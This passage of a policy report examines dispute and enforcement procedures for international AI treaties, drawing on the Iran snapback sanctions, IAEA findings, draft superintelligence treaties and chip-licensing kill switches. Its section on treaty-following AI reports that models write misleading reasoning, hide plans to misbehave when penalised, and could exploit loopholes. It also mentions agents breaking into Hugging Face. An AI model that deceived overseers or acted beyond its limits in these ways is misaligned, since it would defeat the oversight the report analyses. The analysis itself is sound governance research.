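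In both years the result matched what most of the Council wanted. In 2020, 13 other Council members opposed Washington, and the automatic rule did not work as Washington thought it should. The snapback is therefore less automatic in practice than its text suggests, which may make it more acceptable to states that worry about a single accuser triggering penalties.

### Whether the sanctions really returned

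Russia's ambassador told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025), China, Iran and Russia again called the E3's move legally flawed and said that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired that day. But under the resolution's own terms, it doesn't expire that way if the old sanctions have already returned. Each side's conclusion depends on whether the E3's notification was valid, and the resolution names no court to settle that.

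The old resolutions provide for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from holding a meeting on the committee's work. No member can veto a procedural vote, so they lost, by 11 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. In April, however, they rejected all eight experts whom the UN's staff had proposed. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that by September the committee still had no chair and could not work. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel's mandate by a year, although 11 members voted for it.

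Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bind every UN member, even without a panel of experts. Russia and China don't accept this, and she accused Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions. Nobody can say with much confidence how far other states comply, because the experts who would have investigated never started work. France is studying how to enforce the sanctions without the panel. One option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments formed after Russia ended the panel on North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

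The snapback removed the veto from one vote, but Russia and China could still block the later decisions that make sanctions work. A treaty with an automatic penalty would have to make the penalty's administration automatic too. For example, the chair could rotate in alphabetical order, and the head of the technical staff could appoint experts unless a majority objected.

The threat also probably failed to deter Iran, which built up its uranium even though the E3 could have restored the sanctions at almost any time after 2019. American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose. Iran had also warned in 2015 that it would treat any return of UN sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Once states have imposed the whole penalty, they have little left to threaten and little to offer except lifting it.

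### The atomic energy agency's slower route

At the IAEA, a Board of 35 member states decides whether a state has broken its nuclear obligations. Inspectors report to the Board, which can find a state non-compliant by a simple majority and refer the case to the Security Council. The Board has no fixed deadline for a finding, and nothing happens to the accused state unless the Board votes.

In 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at a site that Iran had never declared. The Board first formally called on Iran to cooperate in June 2020. In November 2024 it asked for a comprehensive report, which it received in May 2025. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Its only previous non-compliance finding against Iran had come almost 20 years earlier. The 2025 decision imposed no penalty and did not yet refer the case to the Council.

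Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The sequence doesn't show that the finding caused the strikes. An air campaign of that size takes months to prepare, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the preparations in November 2024. The vote may have affected the date or made the attack easier to justify, but it can't explain the decision by itself. DW (2025) reported that the United States had also held direct talks with Iran and called them useful, but it still joined the strikes.

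Israel was not a party to the nuclear deal and had no vote on the Board or the Council, so it had little reason to feel bound by their procedures. But the United States also attacked, even though it had just voted for the Board's finding and had a permanent seat on the Council. Having a say in a procedure is evidently not enough to make a government wait for it. Both governments could also argue that a faster finding would have left Iran's equipment running, because findings and sanctions do not physically dismantle centrifuges.

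The strikes then damaged the review, because Iran shut out the inspectors, who have been unable to verify its most highly enriched uranium since. When the E3 demanded in August that Iran account for this material, the bombing had caused part of the gap in the evidence.

A government that believes a rival is days away from completing a dangerous AI model would have a similar reason not to wait. The snapback takes 65 days, which would be far too slow for a training run that takes three days. A computing halt that both sides could verify would probably do more to persuade that government to wait than a promise of penalties two months later.

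### Who must act, and what happens if nobody does

Every procedure for imposing a penalty or opening a site to inspection has a default outcome if nobody decides. The side hurt by that outcome has to gather the votes to prevent it, and a deadline puts pressure only on that side.

| Decision | Who must act to change the default | Votes needed | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UN sanctions | Accusers | 9 of 15, with no veto | None | No sanctions |
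| Snapback on Iran | Defenders of sanctions relief | 9 of 15, with no veto | 30 days | Sanctions return |
| IAEA finding of non-compliance | Accusers | Majority of those voting | None | No finding |
| SALT commission | Both governments | Both | None | The question stays open |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Opponents of the inspection | 31 of 41 | 12 hours | Inspection goes ahead |
| Inspection under the test-ban treaty | Supporters of the inspection | 30 of 51 | 96 hours | No inspection |
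| WTO panel ruling without an appeal | Opponents of the ruling | Every member | 60 days | Ruling can take effect after a formal adoption |
| WTO panel ruling under appeal | Supporters of new appeal judges | Every member | None | Ruling has no effect |
| Expiring chip licence | Issuer of the licence | Depends on the treaty | Expiry date | Chip stops or slows down |

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both set short deadlines, but delay helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty. A drafter who copied only the number of hours could therefore favor the side they didn't intend to.

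Whether the accuser can vote matters as much as the size of the majority needed to stop the penalty. Under the snapback, Britain or France could complain and then veto any attempt to keep sanctions on Iran from returning. At the WTO, the winner of a case can insist that the ruling be adopted. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the accuser from the vote on stopping an inspection it requested. That is a better model for a penalty that starts on one state's complaint, because it prevents the accuser from deciding the outcome alone.

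### What each default costs

Suppose 100 complaints reach the reviewers, 60 about real violations and 40 about innocent states. The reviewers would decide every case correctly without interference, but whichever side benefits from the default can deadlock half of the cases it would otherwise lose.

If the default is no penalty, the accused state and its allies cause the deadlocks, and 30 violators go unpunished. If the default is a penalty, the accusers cause the deadlocks, and 20 innocent states are wrongly penalized. Defaulting to a penalty produces fewer errors, but it is the worse choice if a wrongful penalty does twice as much damage as an unpunished violation, because 20 wrongful penalties then do as much damage as 40 unpunished violations.

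More generally, let $p$ and $C$ again be the probability of a violation, here in a deadlocked case, and the cost of a wrongful penalty, and let $H$ be the harm if a violator goes unpunished. If a penalty stops all of that harm, it is the better default when $(1-p)C$ is less than $pH$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If $C$ is twice $H$, the penalty is better only when the probability of a violation is above two thirds.

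The default also changes which complaints governments file. If a complaint leads to a penalty unless others vote to stop it, even a government with a weak case has a reason to try, as the United States did in 2020. Weak complaints lower $p$, which weakens the argument for making penalties the default. If penalties instead need a vote to take effect, a government with good evidence may not bother to complain about a state with powerful allies. Nobody has measured either effect for an arms agreement.

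### A mild measure by default and a vote for a severe one

The snapback could only restore all the old sanctions together, so the E3 could not use it to bring back just the arms embargo. That may be one reason they waited so long to use it. A treaty could instead impose a mild measure automatically when reviewers deadlock and require a vote for anything severe.

Let the mild measure cost $c$ if the accused is innocent, and let it prevent a share $s$ of the harm from a real violation. Its expected loss is

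$$(1-p)c + p(1-s)H$$

The table below uses invented values: $H$ is 100, $C$ is 200, $c$ is 20 and $s$ is 70 percent. The probabilities come from the example of successive checks, after one, two and three independent checks.

| Chance of a violation | Loss with no measure | Loss with a mild measure | Loss with a severe penalty | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 20 | 192 | No measure |
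| 41% | 41 | 24 | 118 | Mild measure |
| 97% | 97 | 30 | 6 | Severe penalty |

With these values, the mild measure is the best default between about 22 and 86 percent. The default could therefore change as a case advances. A first alarm would have no automatic consequence, a second check would bring a mild measure, and a third would bring a severe penalty unless a large majority voted to stop it. Iran's case was near the top of this scale when the E3 acted, because inspectors had reported for years that Iran was over the limits.

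Like the earlier rule on delay, the best default depends on how large people think the harms are. If $H$ were 100 times larger, the severe penalty would be the best default above a threshold of about 6 percent, though a larger $C$ would raise that threshold again. Negotiators would probably have to agree on numbers that neither side believes.

In the Estmark case, inspectors confirmed an undeclared cluster, but the finding on the training limit depended on how the panel counted two runs. Under a mixed rule, resident inspectors could have moved in as soon as the cluster was confirmed. A halt to Estmark's chip imports would have needed, say, a two-thirds vote.

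The mild measure also needs a default for when it ends. If it lapsed after 60 days unless the panel renewed it, Estmark would gain by stalling the panel, but if it continued until the panel lifted it, Norland could stall and keep inspectors in a rival's data centre for years without proving anything. An innocent state can tolerate resident inspectors even if the case drags on. A cap on the cluster's computing would harm its owner more every week, so the treaty should make a cap expire early unless the accuser produces new evidence.

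## Dispute procedures in draft AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty detailed enough to compare with the procedures of existing institutions. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the Estmark example, and requires states to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents at a declared and monitored site. The authors call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators and experts to revise the text.

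A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its dispute article is almost identical, but a different council decides the cases. Its authors warn that they are not well versed in international law.

### Deadlines for the accused and none for the council

Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about an ambiguous situation or a possible breach by notifying the other state and informing the treaty's Director-General and Executive Council. That state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The article doesn't specify whether the five days start with the notice or the acknowledgement, so a state that takes the full 36 hours to acknowledge could claim six and a half days in total.

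If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to help settle it and request a challenge inspection. The Council can have its technical staff gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

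Scher and colleagues took this procedure largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused state ten days to answer. They halved that to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. An undeclared cluster the size of Estmark's could pass their training limit in about two and a half days. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines set in hours and days will be short enough that parties wait for a ruling before acting alone.

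But only the accused faces a deadline. Article XI sets none for the Council to consider a complaint or rule on it, and it attaches no consequence to a late answer. Estmark could send an evasive reply on the fifth day and then wait as long as the Council took. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives its council only 12 hours to stop an inspection.

The draft is also unclear about whether a party must ask for clarification before requesting an inspection, though one added sentence would settle this. Article X allows a party to request an inspection whenever there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and it doesn't require the party to ask for clarification first. But Article XI mentions an inspection only after clarification has failed. An accused state could therefore insist on its five days for clarification, much as China, Iran and Russia have insisted on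 consultation before a chemical weapons inspection.

Once the Council approved an inspection, the accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours, whereas access for a chemical weapons inspection can take 108 hours after the inspectors land. In the meantime, officials could search anyone leaving the site, including people on foot, which would close one gap in the chemical weapons rules. But the clause doesn't mention data leaving over a network. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

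### Whether an accused state could block the case

The Council in the MIRI paper starts with two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and Article X requires it for challenge inspections. Neither article requires an accused member to recuse itself. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese cluster, China could block the inspection. It could presumably block a finding too, although the draft never defines "proactive". Either country could protect an ally in the same way.

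Estmark would have no vote and could block the case only if one of the two powers helped it. It would have some influence over the inspectors, because both the accuser and the inspected state must approve the team. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent long arguments. But the draft doesn't say whether Estmark could reject a listed inspector on the day.

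Changing the voting rule wouldn't help much while the Council has two members. A majority would still require both of them, and excluding the accused would leave its rival to decide alone. Adding members while keeping the consensus rule would make approval less likely. If each member independently agreed to 80 percent of justified inspections, a council of two would approve 64 percent of them and a council of five 33 percent.

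Scher and colleagues say they modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council votes to stop it, but Scher and colleagues reversed that default. They also compare their own Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board decides by majority and was able to find Iran in non-compliance without consensus.

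The authors give the two powers control for political reasons. They think no AI agreement would work without both countries, and they expect each to rely on its own intelligence anyway. The technical staff must therefore pass everything they learn to both governments without filtering it. The draft resembles the SALT commission in this respect, except that the two powers would also judge all the other parties.

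At declared sites, requiring both governments' consent favours caution, because a training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector have both approved it in writing. The United States could stop a Chinese run at a declared data centre by withholding its signature. But the same requirement would let China keep American inspectors out of an undeclared Chinese warehouse, which is where an accuser most needs access.

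The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has a 15-member Council, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two years. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. An inspection needs eight votes, so an accused state on the Council can vote on its own case but can't block the inspection alone.

A great power trying to block an inspection would need fewer allies than the voting rule suggests. The Council can meet only if two thirds of its 15 members, or ten, attend. Defeating an inspection in a full meeting takes eight members who vote no or abstain, but six could prevent the meeting by staying away. The website draft also doesn't specify whether the "majority" needed for a finding is of all members or of those present. If it is of those present, six members at a meeting of ten could find a great power in breach.

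The larger Council is fairer to the other parties, but the United States and China would probably refuse to let it outvote them on their own data centres. As a compromise, even with two members, the treaty could let an inspection go ahead unless both objected, while still requiring both to agree on a penalty. Each power could then inspect the other, and the annual cap of 20 would limit harassment. The accused could still veto the penalty, but only after inspectors had reported what they found.

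### Who sees the evidence and who can correct a ruling

The two versions also differ on what other governments would learn. In the MIRI paper, only the United States and China have a right to all the evidence. In the website draft, the treaty's agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run broke the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to judge for itself. Other governments could therefore check an accusation, as Norway did in the Kara Sea case, but only after the agency had reached a conclusion.

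Neither version provides an appeal against a finding. Scher and colleagues suggest in their commentary that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly or Security Council, as the chemical weapons council can. This would help the Council enforce a decision, but it wouldn't give the accused a second hearing. In the website draft, a conference of all parties considers compliance matters that the Council reports, but the draft doesn't specify whether the conference could overturn a finding.

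The WTO's experience suggests that parties also need a way to correct an interpretation they dislike. In the MIRI paper, the Council can amend the treaty by consensus without the other parties' approval, so the two governments that judge a dispute could also rewrite the rule. In the website draft, a majority of the Council can change technical definitions, but a single state can block an amendment to the treaty itself.

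### What the definitions settle in advance

The drafts partly answer the question that divided the Estmark panel, which was whether two training runs on the same model count as one. Suppose that case is scaled down by a factor of ten to fit the drafts' lower limit, so that Estmark uses $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train a model and later another $3 \times 10^{23}$. Estmark is in breach whether or not the runs count as one. If the second run continues the first, the total is ten percent over the limit. If it is a separate run on a finished model, the drafts call it post-training, for which the limit is $10^{23}$.

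A violator could also do ten post-training runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each. Each run would stay under the limit, but together they would use nine times the limit. The definitions don't say when several such runs count as one, so the Council would have to decide.

If a state's AI development exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the drafts require everyone to assume that the state is pursuing superintelligence. The Council therefore doesn't have to determine intent, and a violator can't excuse itself simply by claiming another aim. But the assumption covers an engineer's mistake in counting FLOP as well as a secret weapons project, and the text doesn't say whether the accused can rebut it. This matters because the next article makes the pursuit of superintelligence a ground for using force.

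### Acting first and answering for it later

Article XII lets a party act without waiting for the Council when there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to start. The party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or attack the hardware with military force, as long as the action is necessary and proportionate. The target can be a state outside the treaty.

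The draft calls such actions a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, except in emergencies or "time-sensitive situations". The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, although it can delay doing so for security reasons. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise the state if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

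Suppose Norland learns on a Monday that Estmark may be running a forbidden training job in its warehouse. Under Article XI, Estmark has until Saturday to explain. Under Article XII, Norland could disable the warehouse by cyberattack that night and defend its evidence later. If the warehouse turned out to be only used for cold storage, the Council could reprimand Norland, but nobody could undo the damage.

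There is a strong case that this exception undermines prior review. A training run that lasts days is always time-sensitive, so the exception could cover nearly every serious case. The state that wants to act also decides whether its evidence is credible. In the earlier Bayes example, a first alarm was right only 4 percent of the time, yet a frightened government might think it credible enough to act on.

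A state that fears an attack also has less reason to answer questions frankly during consultation, because a frank answer could provide evidence to justify one. The parties promise not to retaliate against justified actions, but the target would have to decide within hours whether an attack was justified, long before the Council had reviewed it.

Later review would also do little to restrain the two states most able to act alone. Under the MIRI paper's consensus rule, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft is better here because a majority can condemn the action and the Council must report to the conference of all parties.

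Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They prefer to write this down, though other treaties leave it unsaid, because clear consequences deter violators better and a written clause can limit the use of force. They also hope Article XI will minimize unnecessary attacks.

The paper is right that states will keep the option of military strikes, as the June 2025 strikes on Iran showed. It cites those strikes as a precedent, although Iran responded by shutting out inspectors. It acknowledges that precedents show only that an approach is feasible, not that it works.

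Their reply doesn't explain why the treaty should authorise an attack before anyone has reviewed the evidence. A treaty could accept that states may act alone in an emergency and still require them to show the Director-General their evidence first, even if only by a few hours. The Council also needs a deadline, because a government is unlikely to wait for a ruling if it doesn't know when one will come.

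A state that lost a dispute could not easily escape by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that other states might still use Protective Actions against it. The authors concede that such barriers are hard to maintain and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

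### Safety institutes, certificates and shared evidence

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on the judgment of technical experts at AI safety institutes, which many governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a computing threshold and examine any model above it during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused.

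| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | United States and China at first | Council of 15 | Safety institutes judge the risk, and states enforce a pause |
| Vote for an inspection | Every Council member | 8 of 15 | No rule |
| Vote for a finding | Every Council member | A majority | No rule |
| Main evidence | State intelligence, whistleblowers, monitoring and inspections | The same | Tests of the model, with safety cases where required |
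| Time for the accused to explain | 5 days | 5 days | No rule |
| Time for the decision | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Appeal against the decision | None | None | None |

Test results are harder to judge than a FLOP count. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The British institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe. A developer ordered to pause would often have a reasonable objection, so this treaty needs a dispute procedure even more than a treaty based on FLOP does.

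The proposal partly answers this by requiring the developer to convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, so doubt leads to a pause. But it has no way to settle disagreements between institutes. An institute may get the deepest access only to models built in its own country, leaving the others to accept its results. The American institute could then clear an American model that its foreign counterparts considered dangerous. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

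They also leave it to states to enforce a pause, which would have to stop their own companies. They suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but don't say who could order one.

Robert Trager and others proposed another approach in 2023. An International AI Organisation would certify that a country enforces agreed standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A country would therefore face restrictions until it earned a certificate, and its accusers wouldn't need to win a vote on a penalty. The organisation would be under heavy pressure, especially when deciding whether to withdraw a certificate from a large trading power.

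*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers the evidence that states would need. It defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. One state tries to show that it is keeping the agreement, and the other examines the evidence and draws its own conclusion, much as governments do under the test-ban treaty. The report treats the choice of a supervising institution as a political decision for states.

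Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet reliably verify rules about the computing inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install verification hardware in data centres and build a separate centre that both sides had checked. This shared centre could analyse sensitive records without revealing their contents. Its results could also help a treaty council, because neither side could easily dismiss them as the other's invention. Until such a centre or something similar exists, a council would have to rely heavily on intelligence reports and inspectors, which an accused state would find easier to dispute.

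### AI systems that would follow a treaty themselves

The law article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to prevent some treaty breaches instead of punishing them. States increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The article suggests designing these agents to obey their government unless an instruction would violate a chosen treaty. For example, an agent would refuse an order to attack another country's power grid if the treaty forbade it. A mistaken refusal would mainly harm the government that deployed the agent, so such agents are less likely to start a conflict than a system that shuts down a rival's chips.

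The agent would be the first to interpret the treaty, since it has to decide whether each action is legal. The article considers two sources of guidance for it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting international agreements. Alternatively, a purpose-built treaty could include its own rules of interpretation and a court or arbitration panel.

An agent that works for a government might tend to interpret a treaty in ways that suit that government. The article warns that agents on different sides could act on opposite interpretations and bring their governments into conflict. In the Estmark case, an Estmark agent might treat the two training runs as separate while a Norland agent combined them. Each would be following the treaty as it understood it, and a person or panel would have to decide which was right.

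Asking the agents to explain themselves might not resolve the dispute. The article cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can contain misleading justifications. Experiments also showed that penalising a model for openly planning misbehaviour can teach it to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. A reviewer who read only the explanation might therefore miss the real reason for a decision.

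One practical answer in the article is for governments to test the agents on many cases until all parties accept their interpretations, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reach them. We evaluate human judges similarly, by whether their rulings are consistent and free from improper influence. But the article notes that we have some reason to assume human judges share the concepts of the people who wrote the law, and we may not be able to assume this about AI.

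Testing could settle many routine questions before anyone relied on the agents. It seems less suited to the most important disputes, which tend to arise from situations nobody foresaw. Governments would also have to agree on the right answer to each test case, which would add many hypothetical disputes to the negotiations. After a real ruling, they would need to update and retest every agent.

*Treaty-Following AI* also notes that an agent might exploit a loophole by reasoning that treaties bind states and therefore don't apply to it. Governments could close this loophole by naming the agents that the treaty covers. The article also argues that international law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it. Under the law of state responsibility, a state can generally be held responsible even if it didn't intend to do wrong, so a government could not escape responsibility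 by blaming its agent's mistake.

The article covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. Its proposal would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they belonged to a company. Even among state agents, some breaches would be harder to notice than others. Other countries would quickly see that an agent had failed to deliver promised technology, but without inspectors they might not learn for a long time that a government was using agents for forbidden AI research on its own networks.

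## Restricting computing while a case is under review

A data centre can do a great deal of forbidden computing while its government is still drafting a reply. Take the MIRI draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP and its five-day clarification period. Baker and colleagues put the peak speed of an H100 at $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that makes training faster. If engineers achieve half of that speed, the computation that $N$ chips do in $t$ seconds is

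$$F = N \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times t$$

| Chips | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Computation in five days | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | $4.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 43 |

These assumptions favour a violator more than those in the earlier examples, which used $10^{15}$ operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, and they make the same chips about 2.5 times faster. Scher and colleagues also assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation when they estimate training costs, so the figures are reasonable, but 100,000 chips working on one job might well be slower. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the larger cluster would pass the limit in 28 hours, and the run may have started before the alarm.

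If reviewers want their decision to affect whether the model exists, someone has to restrict the hardware within hours.

### Responses short of a penalty

Baker and colleagues list what the side checking compliance can do when its evidence is inconclusive, from the mildest response to the harshest. A request for clarification takes almost no effort and can clear up a clerical mistake, but the chips keep running in the meantime. A focused investigation concentrates inspectors, interviews and technical tests on the suspicious site, but it doesn't stop the chips either. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a facility after an ambiguous result, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

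If that fails, investigators can ask to see more than the rules normally allow. A compliance test might ordinarily report only "yes" or "no". Letting it report a few kilobytes would tell reviewers much more, but might also reveal a secret algorithm. In the most intrusive version, foreign inspectors read the developer's code. An innocent company with valuable methods might rather switch its chips off for a week than reveal them.

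A precautionary pause means turning off some or all of a state's clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because of the economic cost. It is the one response on their list designed to stop the computing at once. But it gives assurance only about declared clusters, so Estmark could shut down every registered data centre while the warehouse kept running.

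The last proposed option is a partial or occasional penalty for repeated ambiguous incidents. Suppose each ambiguous incident carries a 20 percent chance of a penalty. A cheating state that needs ten such incidents has an 89 percent chance of at least one penalty, but an honest state with three faulty meter readings has a 49 percent chance. This may deter cheating, but it punishes states without a finding that they broke the treaty, and a government would have trouble explaining to its voters that it had been penalized by chance.

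### Getting the decision to the chips

The simplest method is to send the chips a shut-off signal once reviewers decide to stop them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects this method because no signal can reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. A violator would presumably keep its chips in those conditions.

An expiring chip licence avoids the problem because it needs no signal to stop the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how it could work through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip:

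1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's work).
2. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number. The chip holds a matching public key, which lets it check the signature but not forge one.
3. The chip records the licence number so that its owner can't use the file again.
4. The chip counts down its allowance as it works, and halts at zero until it receives another licence.

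Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would count FLOP instead of clock cycles, call such a licence a "controllable pause button" for chips that are already in use. The pause may come late, though, because Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last nearly seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s renewed its licences just before an alarm, it could do 58 times as much computation as the draft treaty's limit before it stopped. Licences would have to last less than three hours to keep the cluster below the limit.

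With licences that short, a broken connection could shut down an honest data centre. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends licences valid for a period such as days, so that operators have time to restore the connection. His firmware design may need even longer ones, because current chips might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of secure memory for recording old licences. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days to cover five years. The chip could instead send a new random number with each request and accept only a licence issued for that number, which removes the need for a record but makes the system more complex. Owners might also hoard licences for use during a halt, so regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

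A cap on speed or networking would leave a data centre partly working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. A speed cap alone does little to restrict a large cluster, since 100,000 chips at a tenth of their speed would still need only five days to do 4.3 times the permitted amount of computation.

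A networking cap is more promising. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links between them and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. A group of 128 H100s would need about 91 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP on its own. The main risk is that engineers are getting better at training over slow links, and the cap does not reduce the total raw capacity of the 781 groups in a large cluster.

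Finally, inspectors could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once a state has moved its chips into monitored facilities, the operator can disconnect a whole facility from a single point. They treat this as a last resort, but it works on any chip. The inspectors would need to be on site already, because a team sent after the alarm could arrive too late.

| Method | Can it stop a hidden cluster? | Time to take effect | If reviewers deadlock |
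|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off command | Only if the chips are connected | Minutes | Chips keep running |
| Expiring licence | Yes, if the chips have the feature | Hours to weeks | Chips stop when the allowance runs out |
| Speed or networking cap | Only if built into the chips | Hours, if the equipment is ready | No cap starts, and an existing one stays until someone lifts it |
| Power cut by inspectors | No | Minutes, with inspectors on site | Power stays as it is |

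A treaty could combine two of these measures, so that a cluster would split into small groups of chips, instead of stopping, if its licence were not renewed. A deadlock would then lead to a mild restriction. Inspectors could impose the same restriction on a declared site within hours, so the licence would matter mainly for chips that nobody could find.

### Who signs the licences

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Petrie's firmware paper therefore suggests having several regulators sign each licence, or accepting signatures from a fraction of them, such as two thirds.

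Suppose first that every licence needs the signatures of both Norland and Estmark, a two-of-two rule. If Norland suspects a violation, it can withhold its signature, and Estmark's chips will stop without a panel reviewing the evidence. Estmark can then do the same to Norland. The threat of retaliation might discourage frivolous refusals, but a quarrel over tariffs might also lead the two countries to shut down each other's data centres.

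A more ambitious mechanism faces the same difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. This "flexHEG" could prove, for example, that a model used less than a given amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, and might block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months.

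The group that approves those updates could deadlock too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) recognise in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that all the devices would lock if the approvers couldn't agree on the next update, so one approver could refuse to sign to win concessions. They propose letting a fraction or a majority of the approvers extend the existing rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also allows different approvers for different kinds of update. A treaty could therefore require unanimity to change the rules but only two signatures out of five to extend them for a month.

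Now suppose that Norland, Estmark and three other states each hold a key, and that any three signatures make a valid licence. If Estmark signs for its own chips and Norland refuses, Estmark needs signatures from two of the other three states. Those three now decide every dispute between the rivals, and if they act together they can license chips anywhere without either rival's consent. Both rivals will therefore put pressure on them. If one of the three depends on Estmark for trade or protection, Estmark has to persuade only one more. The United States and China would probably want a say in choosing those three states.

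A larger group copes better with lost and stolen keys. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its key and a separate 5 percent chance of having it stolen.

| Rule | Chance that too few keys remain to issue licences | Chance that a thief can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

These figures hold only if the failures are independent. If all five states stored their keys in the same model of secure device, one flaw could expose all five keys. A bribed official or a captured government has the same effect as a stolen key, but can also refuse to sign. One refusal can stop every chip under the two-of-two rule, while three are needed under three-of-five.

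Losing every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. It also recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. His hardware design builds the public key into the circuit, where nobody can replace it, so an affected batch would presumably accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked.

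In the firmware version, an update can replace a compromised key. But the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware, so anyone with the manufacturer's key could install firmware that ignores licences. If the manufacturer is American, it could bypass a two-of-two rule between Washington and Beijing on its own.

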